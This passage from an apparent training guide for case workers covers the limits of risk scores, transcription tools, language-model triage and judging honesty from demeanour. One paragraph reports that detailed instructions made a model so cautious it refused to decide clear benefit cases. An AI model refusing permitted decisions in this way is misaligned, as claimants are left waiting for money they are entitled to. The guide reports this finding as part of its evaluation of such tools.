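Case workers are the best people to fill in the third column, preferably from cases they have handled recently. Each entry should be something a person saw, heard or looked up. "The family is chaotic" is a conclusion that a colleague can't check. It also helps to note how the information arrived. For instance, the county learned of the boy's statement about his stepfather from a teacher who remembered it.

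### Missing information and the wrong question

The list shows two gaps. One is missing information, of which Kawakami and colleagues collected several examples. In one case, the score seemed to be high mainly because the child's father was on the report, but the call screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode the score. In another, the score was low, but the caller described worrying behaviour by a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no record of the visit, and staff sent the case for investigation.

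The other gap is that the system predicts something different from what the case worker must determine. Allegheny's score predicts whether a child will enter foster care within two years, while its call screeners mostly want to know whether the child is safe now. A supervisor gave the example of teenagers reported only for missing school. Their scores can be high because of their families' long histories, but the supervisor did not think truancy put a 15-year-old at high risk. A call screener also pointed out that the agency's own involvement makes removal more likely, since nobody else can remove a child.

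A case worker can tell the two gaps apart by asking whether the fact in the third column would change the chance of removal. The stepfather's arrival probably would, so it is missing information, and a score of 3 may be too low. The burn may also raise the chance of removal. But the county might have to investigate a fresh burn even if the boy were almost certain to be living at home in two years. In that case the team would be right to override the score, even if it didn't think the prediction was wrong.

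As in Sweden, an analyst who checks only the predicted outcome may count such an override as a mistake. Guerdan, Holstein and Wu (2022), in *Under-reliance or misalignment?*, point out that the predicted outcome can also fail to capture harm. If a team follows a low score and the child stays at home and suffers undiscovered abuse, the analyst may record a success.

Guerdan and colleagues give an example from the courts of a justified override. Models often rate young defendants as high risk because young people are more likely to be arrested again. Judges sometimes release them anyway because they consider young people less to blame. Training those judges to follow the score more often would teach them to ignore how much a defendant is to blame, which they have reason to consider.

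However, staff can too easily ignore the score because it predicts something other than what they have to decide. Allegheny's developers chose a two-year outcome to make staff think beyond the immediate incident. Some staff rejected that idea, while others liked it in principle but did not know how to combine a two-year forecast with a decision about today. Managers have to tell them how, and a workable rule might be to look again at the family's history when a borderline report gets a high score.

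### Telling people about the gaps is not enough

Handing out the list probably won't improve decisions by itself. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a similar idea on 664 people who predicted house prices. Participants saw eight facts about each house and a price predicted by a model that used only five of them. The model had no data on the quality of the materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms or the type of heating. Everyone practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then predicted prices for 12 more without feedback.

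One group got no message about the missing facts, a second got a single message before practice, and a third got that message plus a reminder with every house. Participants with a lot of experience browsing homes had often disregarded the model, but constant reminders made them more likely to start from its price and adjust for the facts it lacked.

However, neither kind of message produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy over no message. With no message, participants' predictions were on average about $17,500 closer to the true price than the model's, compared with $15,600 closer with a single message and $20,200 closer with constant reminders. Among less experienced participants, the single message made predictions worse. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have prompted them to adjust the model's price without showing them how.

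Predicting house prices is very different from child protection work, and these participants had only eight facts to look at. With feedback after every practice house, even those who got no message learned to use the two most useful missing facts. A case worker with a thick file and no feedback might gain more from a reminder, though nobody has shown this. The result gives trainers a reason to keep the list next to the case, rather than hand it out once at induction, and to give new staff practice with it.

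The heating example also shows that a missing fact can add very little to a prediction. Adding the materials rating raised the model's accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, and adding bathrooms raised it by another 4.6, but adding the type of heating contributed only 0.8 because the model already had other facts that mostly conveyed the same information. Similarly, a case worker who learns that a family is short of money may be adding little to a model that already uses the family's benefit records. How far a fact should change a judgement can be calculated, but the case worker first needs to know how reliable the fact is.

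### What gets lost between speech and the file

What a person says may pass through an interpreter, a transcription tool and a summary before anyone decides the case. Each step can change the meaning, and the final text usually reads smoothly even when it has changed. So it makes sense to check that the words are right before interpreting the tone.

An interpreter may speak a different dialect from the client, tidy up a confused answer or drop a phrase that seems unimportant. A case worker who doesn't know the language can't tell when this happens. It helps to ask both people at the start whether they understand each other easily, and to ask again, in different words, about any statement that might decide the case. Machine translation needs a similar check, ideally by someone who speaks the language.

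Dialect causes trouble even when everyone is speaking English. A Scottish mother who says her baby was "greeting" all night means he was crying. Even if a transcription tool got every word right, a summary could still misread this as the baby welcoming people. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) tested Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, on speech from an advice charity in north-east Scotland and a housing association in south-east Scotland. Further training on this kind of speech improved its performance, which suggests that an agency shouldn't rely on accuracy figures from elsewhere.

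The study also looked at individual errors by hand, because the usual measure of accuracy has drawbacks. This is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of words the software replaced, $D$ the number it left out, $I$ the number it added and $N$ the number of words the person spoke. If a child says "he did not hit me" and the transcript has "he did hit me", the rate for that sentence is one in five, or 20 percent. If the child says "I'm gonna leave" and the transcript has "I'm going to leave", the rate is two in three, or 67 percent, though the meaning is the same. In an interview of a thousand words, a lost "not" adds only 0.1 percentage points to the rate. An agency should therefore ask a supplier which words its tool gets wrong as well as how many.

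British social workers have already encountered such errors. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) describes a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, of transcription tools in 17 local authorities. One such tool was in use in 85 authorities in 2025. Social workers were mostly enthusiastic because the tools gave them more time with people, but they had caught gibberish around names and reports of suicidal thoughts that the person had never expressed. CASCAIDr (2026), a British organisation that summarised the same study, adds that the tools made mistakes with accents and dialects, put irrelevant material into children's files and rewrote speech in more formal language. If a tool changes a child's "Daddy goes all shouty" to "father displays verbal aggression", the next reader can no longer tell what the child meant.

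Whoever was in the room is well placed to catch such errors if they check while they still remember the conversation. Some of the social workers spent a few minutes checking and others spent hours, and Parker thinks it is unclear how much is enough. An agency could at least require staff to check names, negatives and any mention of harm against the recording. Subtler problems, such as a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, are harder to spot in a single case. Parker also concedes that the tools' output may be as good as an overworked social worker's own notes, or better, but nobody can say for certain because local authorities have no detailed data on how different tools compare in accuracy or bias.

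Asylum offices have used speech as evidence of where a person comes from. *Einsatz von Akzenterkennungssoftware durch das Bundesamt für Migration und Flüchtlinge* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2017) records German press reports from 2017 that the country's migration office planned to take speech samples from applicants and use software to identify their dialects. In *KI-Einsatz beim BAMF*, Mrkaja (2025) judges the office's digital tools, including this one, to be expensive, error-prone and seldom helpful.

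Ozkul (2022), in the freedom of information request *BAMF's use of Language and Dialect Identification*, asked the office for the tool's current error rate and whether applicants could challenge a wrong result and ask for an analysis by a linguist. Anyone using such a result to decide an asylum case needs the same answers, preferably with a separate error rate for each dialect. If a tool misidentified 15 in 100 speakers and nearly all applicants told the truth about their origins, most of the mismatches it reported would be errors.

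At best, dialect recognition software identifies how someone learned to speak, while the officer wants to know which country they come from and whether they would be in danger there. Dialects cross borders, and a child who grew up in a refugee camp may speak like their neighbours there. An officer or interpreter who recognises an accent by ear faces the same problem and has no error rate to consult.

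Finally, a dialect can affect what a listener thinks of the speaker. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025) reports that large language models, including GPT-5 and Llama, consistently rated dialect speakers less favourably than speakers of Standard German. People have such prejudices too. A counsellor who concludes from a jobseeker's rural accent that he has little education may think she is using evidence of her own, but his school certificate would be much better evidence.

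### Housing, kin, recent change and custom

Case workers tend to feel most confident about the social context in the third column. Some evidence supports their confidence. In Allegheny County, staff were less likely to follow scores that a database fault had made wrong, possibly because of what they knew about the families. But Kawakami and colleagues did not follow up the cases they observed, so their interviews show how staff reason about context but not how often they are right.

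*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two small language models on questionnaires from people seeking help with homelessness in St. Louis. The models compared households two at a time and chose the more vulnerable one. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking, then repeated the whole procedure. If a model had ranked the households in the same order both times, the correlation between its two rankings would have been 1. For single adults, families and young people, the correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. A household's place in the queue could therefore have depended heavily on which run the agency used.

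The models' rankings were also almost unrelated to the city's official vulnerability scores. Neither predicted well which households would get intensive housing support, though the official scores did somewhat better for single adults. What a household gets depends partly on which homes are free that week, so these results do not show that case workers chose badly. Pokharel and colleagues used small models because the records could not leave their own computers. Newer models of this size are much better, but an agency with the same privacy rules should repeat the test before trusting one.

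Case workers can learn things about a home that no questionnaire covers, but they also react to it personally. One of Allegheny's call screeners said that reports of a "dirty house" often left her unsure whether she was seeing a risk or making a moral judgement, and that the score could count for more in such cases, which seems sensible. A trainer could ask staff to replace "dirty" with whatever might hurt the child, such as needles on the floor or no working toilet. If they can't name anything, "dirty" probably reflects the visitor's own standards.

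Models make rather crude mistakes about family relationships. Allegheny's model counts the parents and alleged perpetrators on a report but not how close each of them is to the child. One call screener said that a mother with no history of her own got a score high enough to require an investigation once staff added the father, because he had children with other women who had long histories. Another wondered how much the score reflected people who did not live with the child, such as a father who last saw his 15-year-old son when the boy was 3. Staff sometimes know how involved these people are with the child, and when they don't, a phone call may settle it.

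People can easily mistake their views about what a proper family looks like for knowledge of a particular family. One call screener mentioned a niece who had three children by three fathers and was a good mother, and who would surely get a high score if anyone reported her. A colleague who didn't know the niece might have seen the same household as unstable. The colleague would have called that view context too, without having seen the niece with her children as the call screener had.

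Case workers should have the clearest advantage in noticing recent changes, because records lag behind events. One call screener saw that a parent had a criminal record but had stayed out of trouble for ten years and seemed to have started a new life, so she gave the old offences no weight. She may well have been right. But staff might be quicker to see a new life in people who resemble themselves, so an agency should check whether they accept "things have changed" more readily from some groups than from others. A claim with a date and a source, such as "He finished treatment in March, according to the clinic", is easier to test than "he has turned things around".

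Language models can pick up recent changes from case notes, but they may miss what those changes imply. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child protection agency to test Llama 3.1, a small model that ran on local computers. The model classified 6,031 notes from 100 cases by whether each showed progress on the family's service plan, which lists what the parents have agreed to do. A researcher labelled the same notes by hand and asked two colleagues at the agency about the unclear ones.

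| Length of case | Agreement beyond chance (kappa) | Irrelevant notes the model marked as progress | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 0.60 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.55 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 0.40 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388 days or more | 0.47 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The model did worse in longer cases, where events had often made the plan out of date. A plan might call for a father to spend time with his child, but then a court puts him under house arrest and he can't visit. The notes are now about custody and lawyers, and the model may still mark them as progress.

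The model also missed local terms. In one note, a hospital said that a woman was "on a Form 1", which in Ontario allows doctors to hold someone for a psychiatric assessment. Any local case worker would have connected this with a plan for mental health treatment, but the model did not. Some of its other errors arose partly because the researchers had removed names to protect privacy, which left it unclear who had done what. The people sometimes found the task hard too. They had to discuss whether a case worker who ended up mediating between two parents, which was not her job, had made progress on a plan to find them a mediator.

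Case notes also contain their writers' views. In *Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare*, Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which children in an American programme would not return to their parents. A model that used standard risk assessments identified only 16.7 percent of them, and one that used the topics of case notes identified 35.7 percent. Randomly guessing "won't return" half the time would have identified 50 percent on average. The study covered only 277 families, so this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will predict well once it is given the notes.

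Local custom is hard for both people and software to judge. Allegheny's call screeners thought that some families had high scores because callers from another culture had misunderstood ordinary behaviour and kept reporting it, and that others did because separated parents kept reporting each other. The model treats each new report as a sign of risk, whatever the motive. But the call screeners were inferring motives from phone calls, and a parent who reports an ex-partner out of spite may still be telling the truth.

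Custom can mislead a case worker into overlooking harm or seeing it where there is none. One may excuse a beating because "that's how they discipline children", while another may see neglect when a ten-year-old looks after a baby brother for an hour. Before putting a custom in the third column, a case worker should be able to say who told them about it, whether this family follows it and what it means for this child's safety. They can also ask whether they would draw the same conclusion about a family like their own.

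Facts of this kind may not even reach the file. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes a 2026 article in the *Lancet* by Angela Woods and two colleagues, who warn that AI-written health records may leave out people's social and material circumstances. A case worker who relies on a generated note should therefore check whether it includes details such as the aunt next door.

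### Software that doesn't notice what is missing

A risk score is the same whenever the records are the same, but a language model that answers questions about benefits may give a confident decision when the facts don't support any. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues tested this in *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), with help from Colorado's labour department. They wrote 250 questions about unemployment benefits and deliberately left essential facts out of 56 percent of them.

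In one example, an employer permanently cuts a worker's pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and the worker quits within a week. The usual rate for the job in that area is $32 to $38. Under Colorado's rules, whether she qualifies also depends on whether she objected to the cut, and whether it affected only her or everyone in the same job. Nobody can decide her case until someone finds out.

All the systems could consult the relevant law and the department's guidance. Given a simple instruction to answer accurately, they did well when the facts were complete, but when facts were missing, they correctly declined to decide only 15 percent of the time on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly denied benefits in 68 percent of the cases with missing facts, although none of those cases contained a disqualifying fact.

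| System | Correct with complete facts: simple instruction | Correct with complete facts: detailed instructions | Correct with facts missing: simple instruction | Correct with facts missing: detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84% | 90% | 8% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 | 90% | 88% | 15% | 65% |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 68% | 30% | 90% |
| NotebookLM | 90% | not tested | 8% | not tested |

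Detailed instructions to look for missing facts helped, but they made GPT 5.2 so cautious that it often refused to decide clear cases. A claimant could then be left waiting for money while an official asks unnecessary questions.

A stricter procedure did better. It made the software list everything the law requires, mark each item as present or absent in the case, and review those marks before answering. With this procedure, 89 percent of answers were right, whether the facts were complete or some were missing. Afane and colleagues created the gaps by deleting facts, but facts in real files are often vague or in dispute, so the procedure may do worse there. Still, a benefits officer can write down what the rule requires before reading the software's answer. This makes it much easier to spot an answer that leaves out a requirement.

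### Retesting the list when the system changes

A list goes out of date when someone changes the system, and staff may not notice. In November 2018, Allegheny County stopped using public welfare records in its score, and it added the categories of allegation the same year. When Kawakami and colleagues visited several years later, a supervisor still thought that receiving public assistance raised scores, and others were unsure whether the type of allegation counted.

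Every list of what the system misses should carry a date, the system's version and the name of someone responsible for updating it. The agency can keep a set of old cases and rerun them after each change to the system, altering one fact at a time on a test copy. For a transcription or summarising tool, the set should include local accents, unusual names and interviews in which dropping a "not" would change the meaning. For a tool that answers questions, it should include both complete cases and cases with missing facts. Suppliers can replace a language model without changing anything on the screen, so the contract should require them to tell the agency when they do.

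Replacing the model may change the kind of errors as well as their number. When Afane and colleagues ran their strict procedure on different models, Gemini 3 more often decided cases that lacked essential facts, while GPT 5.2 more often withheld a decision on clear cases. If a supplier switched from Gemini to GPT, staff who had learned to watch for hasty decisions would have to start watching for needless delays.

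## Deciding when nonverbal cues count as evidence

Suppose the boy with the burn goes quiet and steps behind his teacher whenever his stepfather comes to collect him. This behavior belongs in the third column of the list because the model has no record of it. But a case worker who writes "he is terrified of his stepfather" has added an explanation that nobody observed.

Staff tend to use "reading people" both for noticing what someone did and for inferring honesty, danger or motive from that person's manner. People are fairly good at noticing behavior but bad at telling from someone's manner whether that person is honest. Researchers have studied judgments of danger and motive far less, so it is less certain how well staff make them, but the results for honesty give little reason for confidence.

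### Writing down what happened

A useful observation records who did what, when, and what had happened just before. It is specific enough that a colleague in the same room could have disagreed with it. For an injury, it includes the place, size, shape and colour.

| Impression | What the case worker could record instead |
|---|---|
| He is scared of his stepfather | He stepped behind the teacher when his stepfather came in, but ran to his aunt the next day |
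| She is hiding something | She gave two different dates for the move |
| The home felt tense | The mother stopped talking each time her partner entered the room |
| He can't be bothered | He missed two of his last four appointments |

The entries on the right can still mislead. The mother may have stopped talking because her partner was on the phone. But someone can ask her why she stopped, which is hard to do with an entry like "tense".

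### Judging honesty from manner

The standard estimate of how well people spot lies comes from *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined studies in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. Without special aids or training, they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of true statements.

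If 20 of 100 applicants lie about some point, an official who performs at this average level will suspect about 9 of the 20 liars and about 31 of the 80 honest applicants. So about three-quarters of those suspected will have told the truth.

People look for the wrong signs of lying. Researchers asked more than 2,000 people in nearly 60 countries how they can tell when someone is lying, and the most common answer was that liars look away, according to Science News' *Deception Detection*. Looking away has no real connection with lying. *I Told You So!* (2026) notes that social workers, teachers and police officers share such beliefs. It also cites a review of 158 possible signs of deception, which found that nearly 75 percent had no relationship with lying and that most of the others had a weak one.

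Even the weak relationships may be exaggerated. In *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019), Luke used simulations to show that small studies and a preference for publishing positive results could have greatly inflated the reported relationships. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (2022) concludes from this that, with only a slight publication bias, the evidence would look much the same even if people could not use any of these signs to spot a lie.

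*Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* (Hartwig and Bond, 2014) found that lies were no easier to detect when the liars had strong reasons to succeed. Experienced officials often argue that real liars give themselves away, unlike laboratory liars, who are students with nothing to lose. The paper covered 144 groups of people whose lies researchers had tried to predict with statistical formulas. In 16 of the groups, the liars had strong reasons to succeed, mostly because they were covering up a crime. Lies told with strong emotion were no easier to detect either. One likely reason is that honest people are also under pressure when the stakes are high. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, as nearly every asylum applicant is.

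Hartwig and Bond estimated that the formulas would classify about 68 percent of new statements correctly, so behaviour seems to contain some information that observers miss. But nearly half of the cues in these formulas concerned what people said. The formulas also depend on a large set of statements, made in similar circumstances, that researchers already know to be true or false, and a case worker has no such set for her clients.

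### An experiment with a game show

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2023) tested people on conversations with real money at stake, using clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*. In the show, two contestants talk for about 20 seconds, and then each secretly chooses to split or steal a jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. The average jackpot was more than £13,000. Contestants nearly always said they would split, but 46 percent stole.

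Each viewer watched 20 clips and estimated how likely a contestant was to steal. The researchers scored the estimates with a measure called the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It has a simple interpretation. Pick one contestant who stole and one who split, both at random. The AUC is the probability that the viewer gave the one who stole a higher chance of stealing, with ties counting as half:

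$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{steal}} > s_{\text{split}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{steal}} = s_{\text{split}})$$

Here $s$ is the viewer's estimate. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The viewers' AUC was 0.54, so they would have ordered about 54 of 100 such pairs correctly. A second group learned the contestant's real choice after every clip but scored only 0.52. A third group watched with the sound off and scored 0.49, no better than guessing.

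An algorithm that used facial expressions, voices and words reached 0.71. The clips therefore contained useful information, but this result doesn't show how much of it came from faces. Contestants whose faces the software rated as more scared were less likely to steal, the opposite of what someone looking for nervous liars would expect.

In another experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told viewers that the algorithm had flagged certain contestants as very likely to steal or very likely to split. These flags were right three times out of four. Viewers who saw a flag before the clip relied on it much more than viewers who saw it afterwards. Those who watched first were more confident in their own judgement and thought they were at least as accurate as the algorithm. A case worker who has just formed an impression of a client may feel similarly confident in it when the score appears.

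### Experience and training

Earlier reviews summarised by Hartwig and Bond found that police officers and other supposed experts detect lies only slightly better than chance, just like everyone else. This makes sense if experience rarely brings feedback, since an official who wrongly disbelieves someone may never find out.

Training can improve people's ability to detect deception a little, depending on what it teaches. In *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016) found larger gains from courses about what people say. Courses on body language and tone of voice had only small effects, as did feedback on trainees' judgements. When a course taught signs of truthfulness instead of signs of lying, trainees got better at recognising true statements but not at recognising lies.

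An agency shouldn't spend course time teaching case workers to detect lies from body language. Sporer and Schwandt (2007), in *Moderators of nonverbal indicators of deception*, caution practitioners against using such signs to assess whether a spoken account is true. It is better to teach trainees to examine the account itself, since liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more. However, Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, doubts that cues of this kind can settle whether a specific statement is true, so trainees should ask about a contradiction rather than treat it as proof of a lie.

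### Why the same manner can mean different things

An applicant who has lived through violence may describe it in a flat voice, laugh at the wrong moment or refuse to talk about the worst part. A case worker who expects tears may conclude that nothing happened. Another applicant may cry throughout the interview and still be wrong about an important fact.

Disability creates a similar problem. Lim, Young and Brewer (2022), in *Atypical behaviours found in some mental health conditions negatively affect judgments*, showed 392 people videos of actors to test the effect of looking away, moving about, talking at length and showing little emotion. These behaviours, which can all accompany a mental health or developmental condition, made the speakers seem less credible. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) found that people also strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence. A client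 who seems muddled because of a learning disability or lack of sleep may therefore come across as dishonest.

Norms about eye contact also differ between communities. A young person may look down to show respect for an official, and the official may take it as evasion. Bringing in a colleague from the same community might help, but not completely, because that colleague may also believe that liars look away, a belief common almost everywhere.

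An interpreter sometimes gets the words wrong and also disrupts the timing of the conversation. The applicant may be crying about one answer while the officer is still hearing the one before it. She may look at the interpreter because that is the person who understands her. A long pause may be the interpreter searching for a word, and the tone the officer hears in English is the interpreter's own.

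### What official guidance tells staff

Asylum rules differ on demeanour. In the United States, the REAL ID Act of 2005 allows an official to base a credibility finding on an applicant's "demeanor, candor, or responsiveness", along with all other relevant factors. *Beyond Proof*, a 2013 report by the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, warns against relying on demeanour. UNHCR's position fits the research better. An American trainer can explain that legal permission to consider demeanour doesn't make it an accurate guide to credibility.

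Under child protection guidance, staff should pay attention to behaviour, mostly the child's, but they aren't expected to detect lies. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises practitioners to "consider" maltreatment when a child's behaviour or emotional state changes markedly and neither a medical cause nor a known stressful event fully explains it. "Consider" means that maltreatment is one possible explanation. NICE uses the stronger word "suspect" for some physical signs, such as a burn in the shape of a cigarette or an iron, and adds that suspicion is not proof.

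These two levels are also useful outside England. A withdrawn child gives a case worker a reason to find out more, while the round burn on the boy's arm may justify action by itself. A trainer should still check the current local guidance before teaching either level.

### When watching people does help

Some psychologists think the case against nonverbal evidence has gone too far. They could point to a study that used videotaped police interviews with a convicted serial killer. According to Smithsonian Magazine, 65 English police officers watched him make three true and three false statements in Dutch, so that they had only his behaviour to judge by. They were right 64 percent of the time, which is clearly better than 54 percent, but the study covered only six statements by one man. Officers who said they relied on stereotypes, such as liars looking away, did worst.

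The case for observation is stronger when the observer doesn't have to judge honesty. For *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,208 clips of young children, most of them with a caregiver and each about 12 seconds long. Annotators labelled the clips without sound, recording details such as who looked at what, who acted and how the other person responded. The researchers asked for these details partly because even experts disagree about broader ideas such as "engagement".

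On a large part of this collection, people's answers matched the agreed labels 92 percent of the time for questions about specific actions and gaze, but 79 percent of the time for questions about whether one person had reacted to the other at all. Whether a child flinched *from* somebody is a question of the second kind, so a case worker should note what came just before the flinch and whether it happened again. The questions were multiple choice and the clips were short, so agreement would probably be lower during a chaotic home visit.

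People can also anticipate some behaviour from video. In *Social Intuition vs. Machine Reasoning* (2026), participants predicted whether someone was about to interact with a robot. Their average F1 score was 0.77 with the full video and 0.57 when they saw only a moving skeleton of the person's body. The F1 score accounts for both missed interactions and false alarms, and perfect predictions would score 1. However, participants agreed less with one another when they saw the full video. The average correlation between their predictions was 0.26, compared with 0.42 for the skeletons.

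More detail seems to have made people more accurate but also to have left more room for personal interpretation. When two case workers visit a home together, each should write down what they saw before they discuss it. If only one of them noticed a child flinch, the file should record that only one did.

### What software can read

Telling staff that software can't understand body language is too simple. Huynh and colleagues gave their questions to a range of models that can process video, but not to the most capable ones available in 2026.

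| Kind of question | People | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ages, place and main activity | 82.1% | 88.5% |
| Specific actions and gaze | 92.4% | 73.7% |
| Who reacted to whom, and why | 86.5% | 68.4% |

The best model was better than people at describing the scene but much worse at following what happened between the child and the adult. When asked what someone was doing at a given moment, the typical model was right about 44 percent of the time if the action lasted less than a second, as a flinch usually does, compared with 60 percent if it lasted five seconds or more.

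*MSIU-Bench* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's strongest models. The test used videos of group conversations, some filmed with a camera worn by a participant. Argon correctly answered 74 percent of the main questions about current interactions, such as who was talking to whom, but only 47 percent of those about how an interaction changed. It often missed the moment when a speaker turned from one person to another. In 101 of the 150 cases in which the camera wearer was not involved, it answered as if they were.

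This weakness may not last. Du and colleagues gave extra training to Gemma 4 12B, a much smaller model, and its accuracy on the questions about change rose from 33 to 71 percent, well above Argon's. They don't report human accuracy on the same questions, so we can't tell from the results whether any of these models is worse than a person.

Software that looks for lies has done little better than people. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old model, and its best accuracy was 57.7 percent. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *DeceptionX*, tested the newer Gemini 3 Pro on three sets of videos. It was right 62 percent of the time on game shows, but only 53 and 52 percent on two sets of laboratory recordings.

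Zhang and colleagues also built their own system for this task. Its accuracy was 61 to 70 percent when its training had included the same kind of video, and 56 to 58 percent when it had not. An agency offered a tool like this should ask the supplier how it performed on interviews like the agency's own, with people who were not in its training data, because an average from game shows would be no use to an asylum office.

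Most casework scores are computed from records and forms, so they don't use nonverbal cues. Even a tool that processes interview audio may produce only a written summary, which leaves out a flinch that nobody mentioned. What a case worker sees is therefore often private evidence that the model lacks entirely, but that doesn't make the worker's impression more reliable.

### A rule and three cases

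Trainees can count a cue as evidence if they can write it down as something that happened and name the fact in the case that it makes more or less likely. If they only have a feeling that someone is lying, hostile or hiding something, they should leave it out of the decision and look for better evidence on the same point. A cue should count for less the more often it would also appear in harmless cases.

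Suppose the boy had no burn, and his teacher was worried only because of how he behaved when he was collected. On three afternoons this month, he moved behind her when his stepfather arrived, but when his aunt collected him, he ran to her. His score is 3. The teacher's account justifies a query because she saw the behaviour more than once, it involved one particular adult, and it suggests that something at home has changed since the records were made. The team should check whether the software found the stepfather's history, and someone should talk to the boy without his stepfather there. The team shouldn't record that the stepfather has hurt him, because the boy may simply resent a new man in the house.

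Suppose the model puts a jobseeker in the low-risk group, but he mumbles and looks at the floor, and his counsellor suspects that he is lying about having applied for jobs. His manner gives her no reason to query the prediction, since he may be shy, depressed or embarrassed to be there. She can ask which employers he wrote to and look at their replies. If she finds that he has applied for nothing in two months, she would have a reason to query the prediction. If she is worried about how he will come across to employers, she would learn more from a practice interview than from his behaviour at the job centre.

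The third case involves an asylum applicant who describes her detention in a flat voice, with long pauses, and gives two different dates for her release. A software-generated summary calls her account "vague and inconsistent", and the officer also felt that she was reciting a story. Her voice and pauses don't count against her. The dates might, but the officer doesn't yet know whether the mistake is hers, the interpreter's or the software's.

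After someone has checked the recording, the officer should interview her again with a different interpreter, allow breaks and ask her to go through the days around her release in her own words. The officer should then put the two dates to her and write down her explanation. Trauma can also disturb memory for dates, so if the two dates still don't match, the officer should look for other evidence of when she was released before deciding what the discrepancy means.

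## Weighing a prediction against one's own evidence

A case worker may be sure of a fact, and sure that the model doesn't use it, without knowing how much it should change the predicted risk. Bayes' rule gives the exact change, but using it requires the risk that the score represents and a measure of how strongly the fact indicates the outcome. Staff will rarely have the second number, so few will ever do the calculation on a real case. The rule is still worth teaching because it shows that a specific disclosure should change the estimate much more than a hunch should.

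### A low score and worrying evidence

Suppose the boy with the burn has a score that implies a 5 percent risk of removal within two years. The figures in this example are illustrative, except the accuracy of hunches. Of 20 children with his score, the authorities will remove 1 and leave 19 at home, so the odds of removal are 1 to 19.

The boy told his teacher that his stepfather burned him. The strength of this evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears when the outcome is coming than when it is not. Suppose 40 percent of the children whom the authorities later remove have made a disclosure this specific, compared with 5 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 40 divided by 5, or 8. To get the new odds, multiply the old odds by this ratio:

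$$\frac{1}{19} \times 8 = \frac{8}{19}$$

Odds of 8 to 19 mean 8 removals among every 27 such children, a risk of about 30 percent.

Trainees who dislike odds can count children instead. Of 2,000 children with this score, the authorities will remove 100, of whom 40 made a disclosure. Of the 1,900 who stay at home, 95 made one. The authorities will therefore remove 40 of the 135 children who made a disclosure, again about 30 percent. Even after a disclosure, removal is less likely than not, because it is rare among children with this score.

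This calculation treats the disclosure as entirely new information. But children who make disclosures may also come from families with more earlier reports, which the score already counts. Suppose half of the disclosure's weight is already in the score. Likelihood ratios multiply, so "half the weight" means half on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 8 is three doublings, and half of that is one and a half doublings, or about 2.8. The risk then rises only to about 13 percent. In general, if $s$ is the share of the weight that the score already contains and $LR$ is the likelihood ratio, then

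$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times LR^{\,1-s}$$

Suppose instead that the boy has said nothing, and the case worker has only a feeling from the stepfather's manner that he is dangerous. People who judge honesty from manner are right about 54 percent of the time. If her feeling were also right 54 percent of the time, for dangerous and harmless men alike, its ratio would be 54 divided by 46, or about 1.17, and the risk would rise from 5 percent to about 5.8 percent.

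### A high score and reassuring evidence

The same rule can also lower the estimated risk. A girl in another family has a score of 20, which on Douglas County's chart means a 35 percent risk, or odds of 35 to 65. Her case worker learns from a clinic that the mother finished treatment in March, and a visit confirms that the grandmother has moved in. Suppose this combination is a quarter as common among children whom the authorities later remove as among other children. The ratio is 1/4, so the new odds are 35 to 260 and the risk falls to about 12 percent.

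If the score already includes half of that weight, the ratio is 1/2 and the risk falls only to about 21 percent. If the case worker has only a good impression of the mother, with the same 54 percent accuracy, the risk falls to about 31 percent.

Whether the team should investigate depends on how bad the agency thinks each kind of error is, as well as the risk. If the agency regards a needless investigation as a tenth as bad as missing a child who needed one, it should investigate whenever the risk is above about 9 percent (odds of 1 to 10). The boy's risk is above that threshold whether it is 13 percent or 30, so the team can decide to investigate without settling how much of the disclosure is already in the score. The girl's risk is also above the threshold, even though the good news cut it by about two-thirds.

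The threshold is a policy decision, so trainers shouldn't leave each trainee to set their own. A fresh burn may still need investigating, whatever the predicted risk of removal.

### Giving the score the same weight every time

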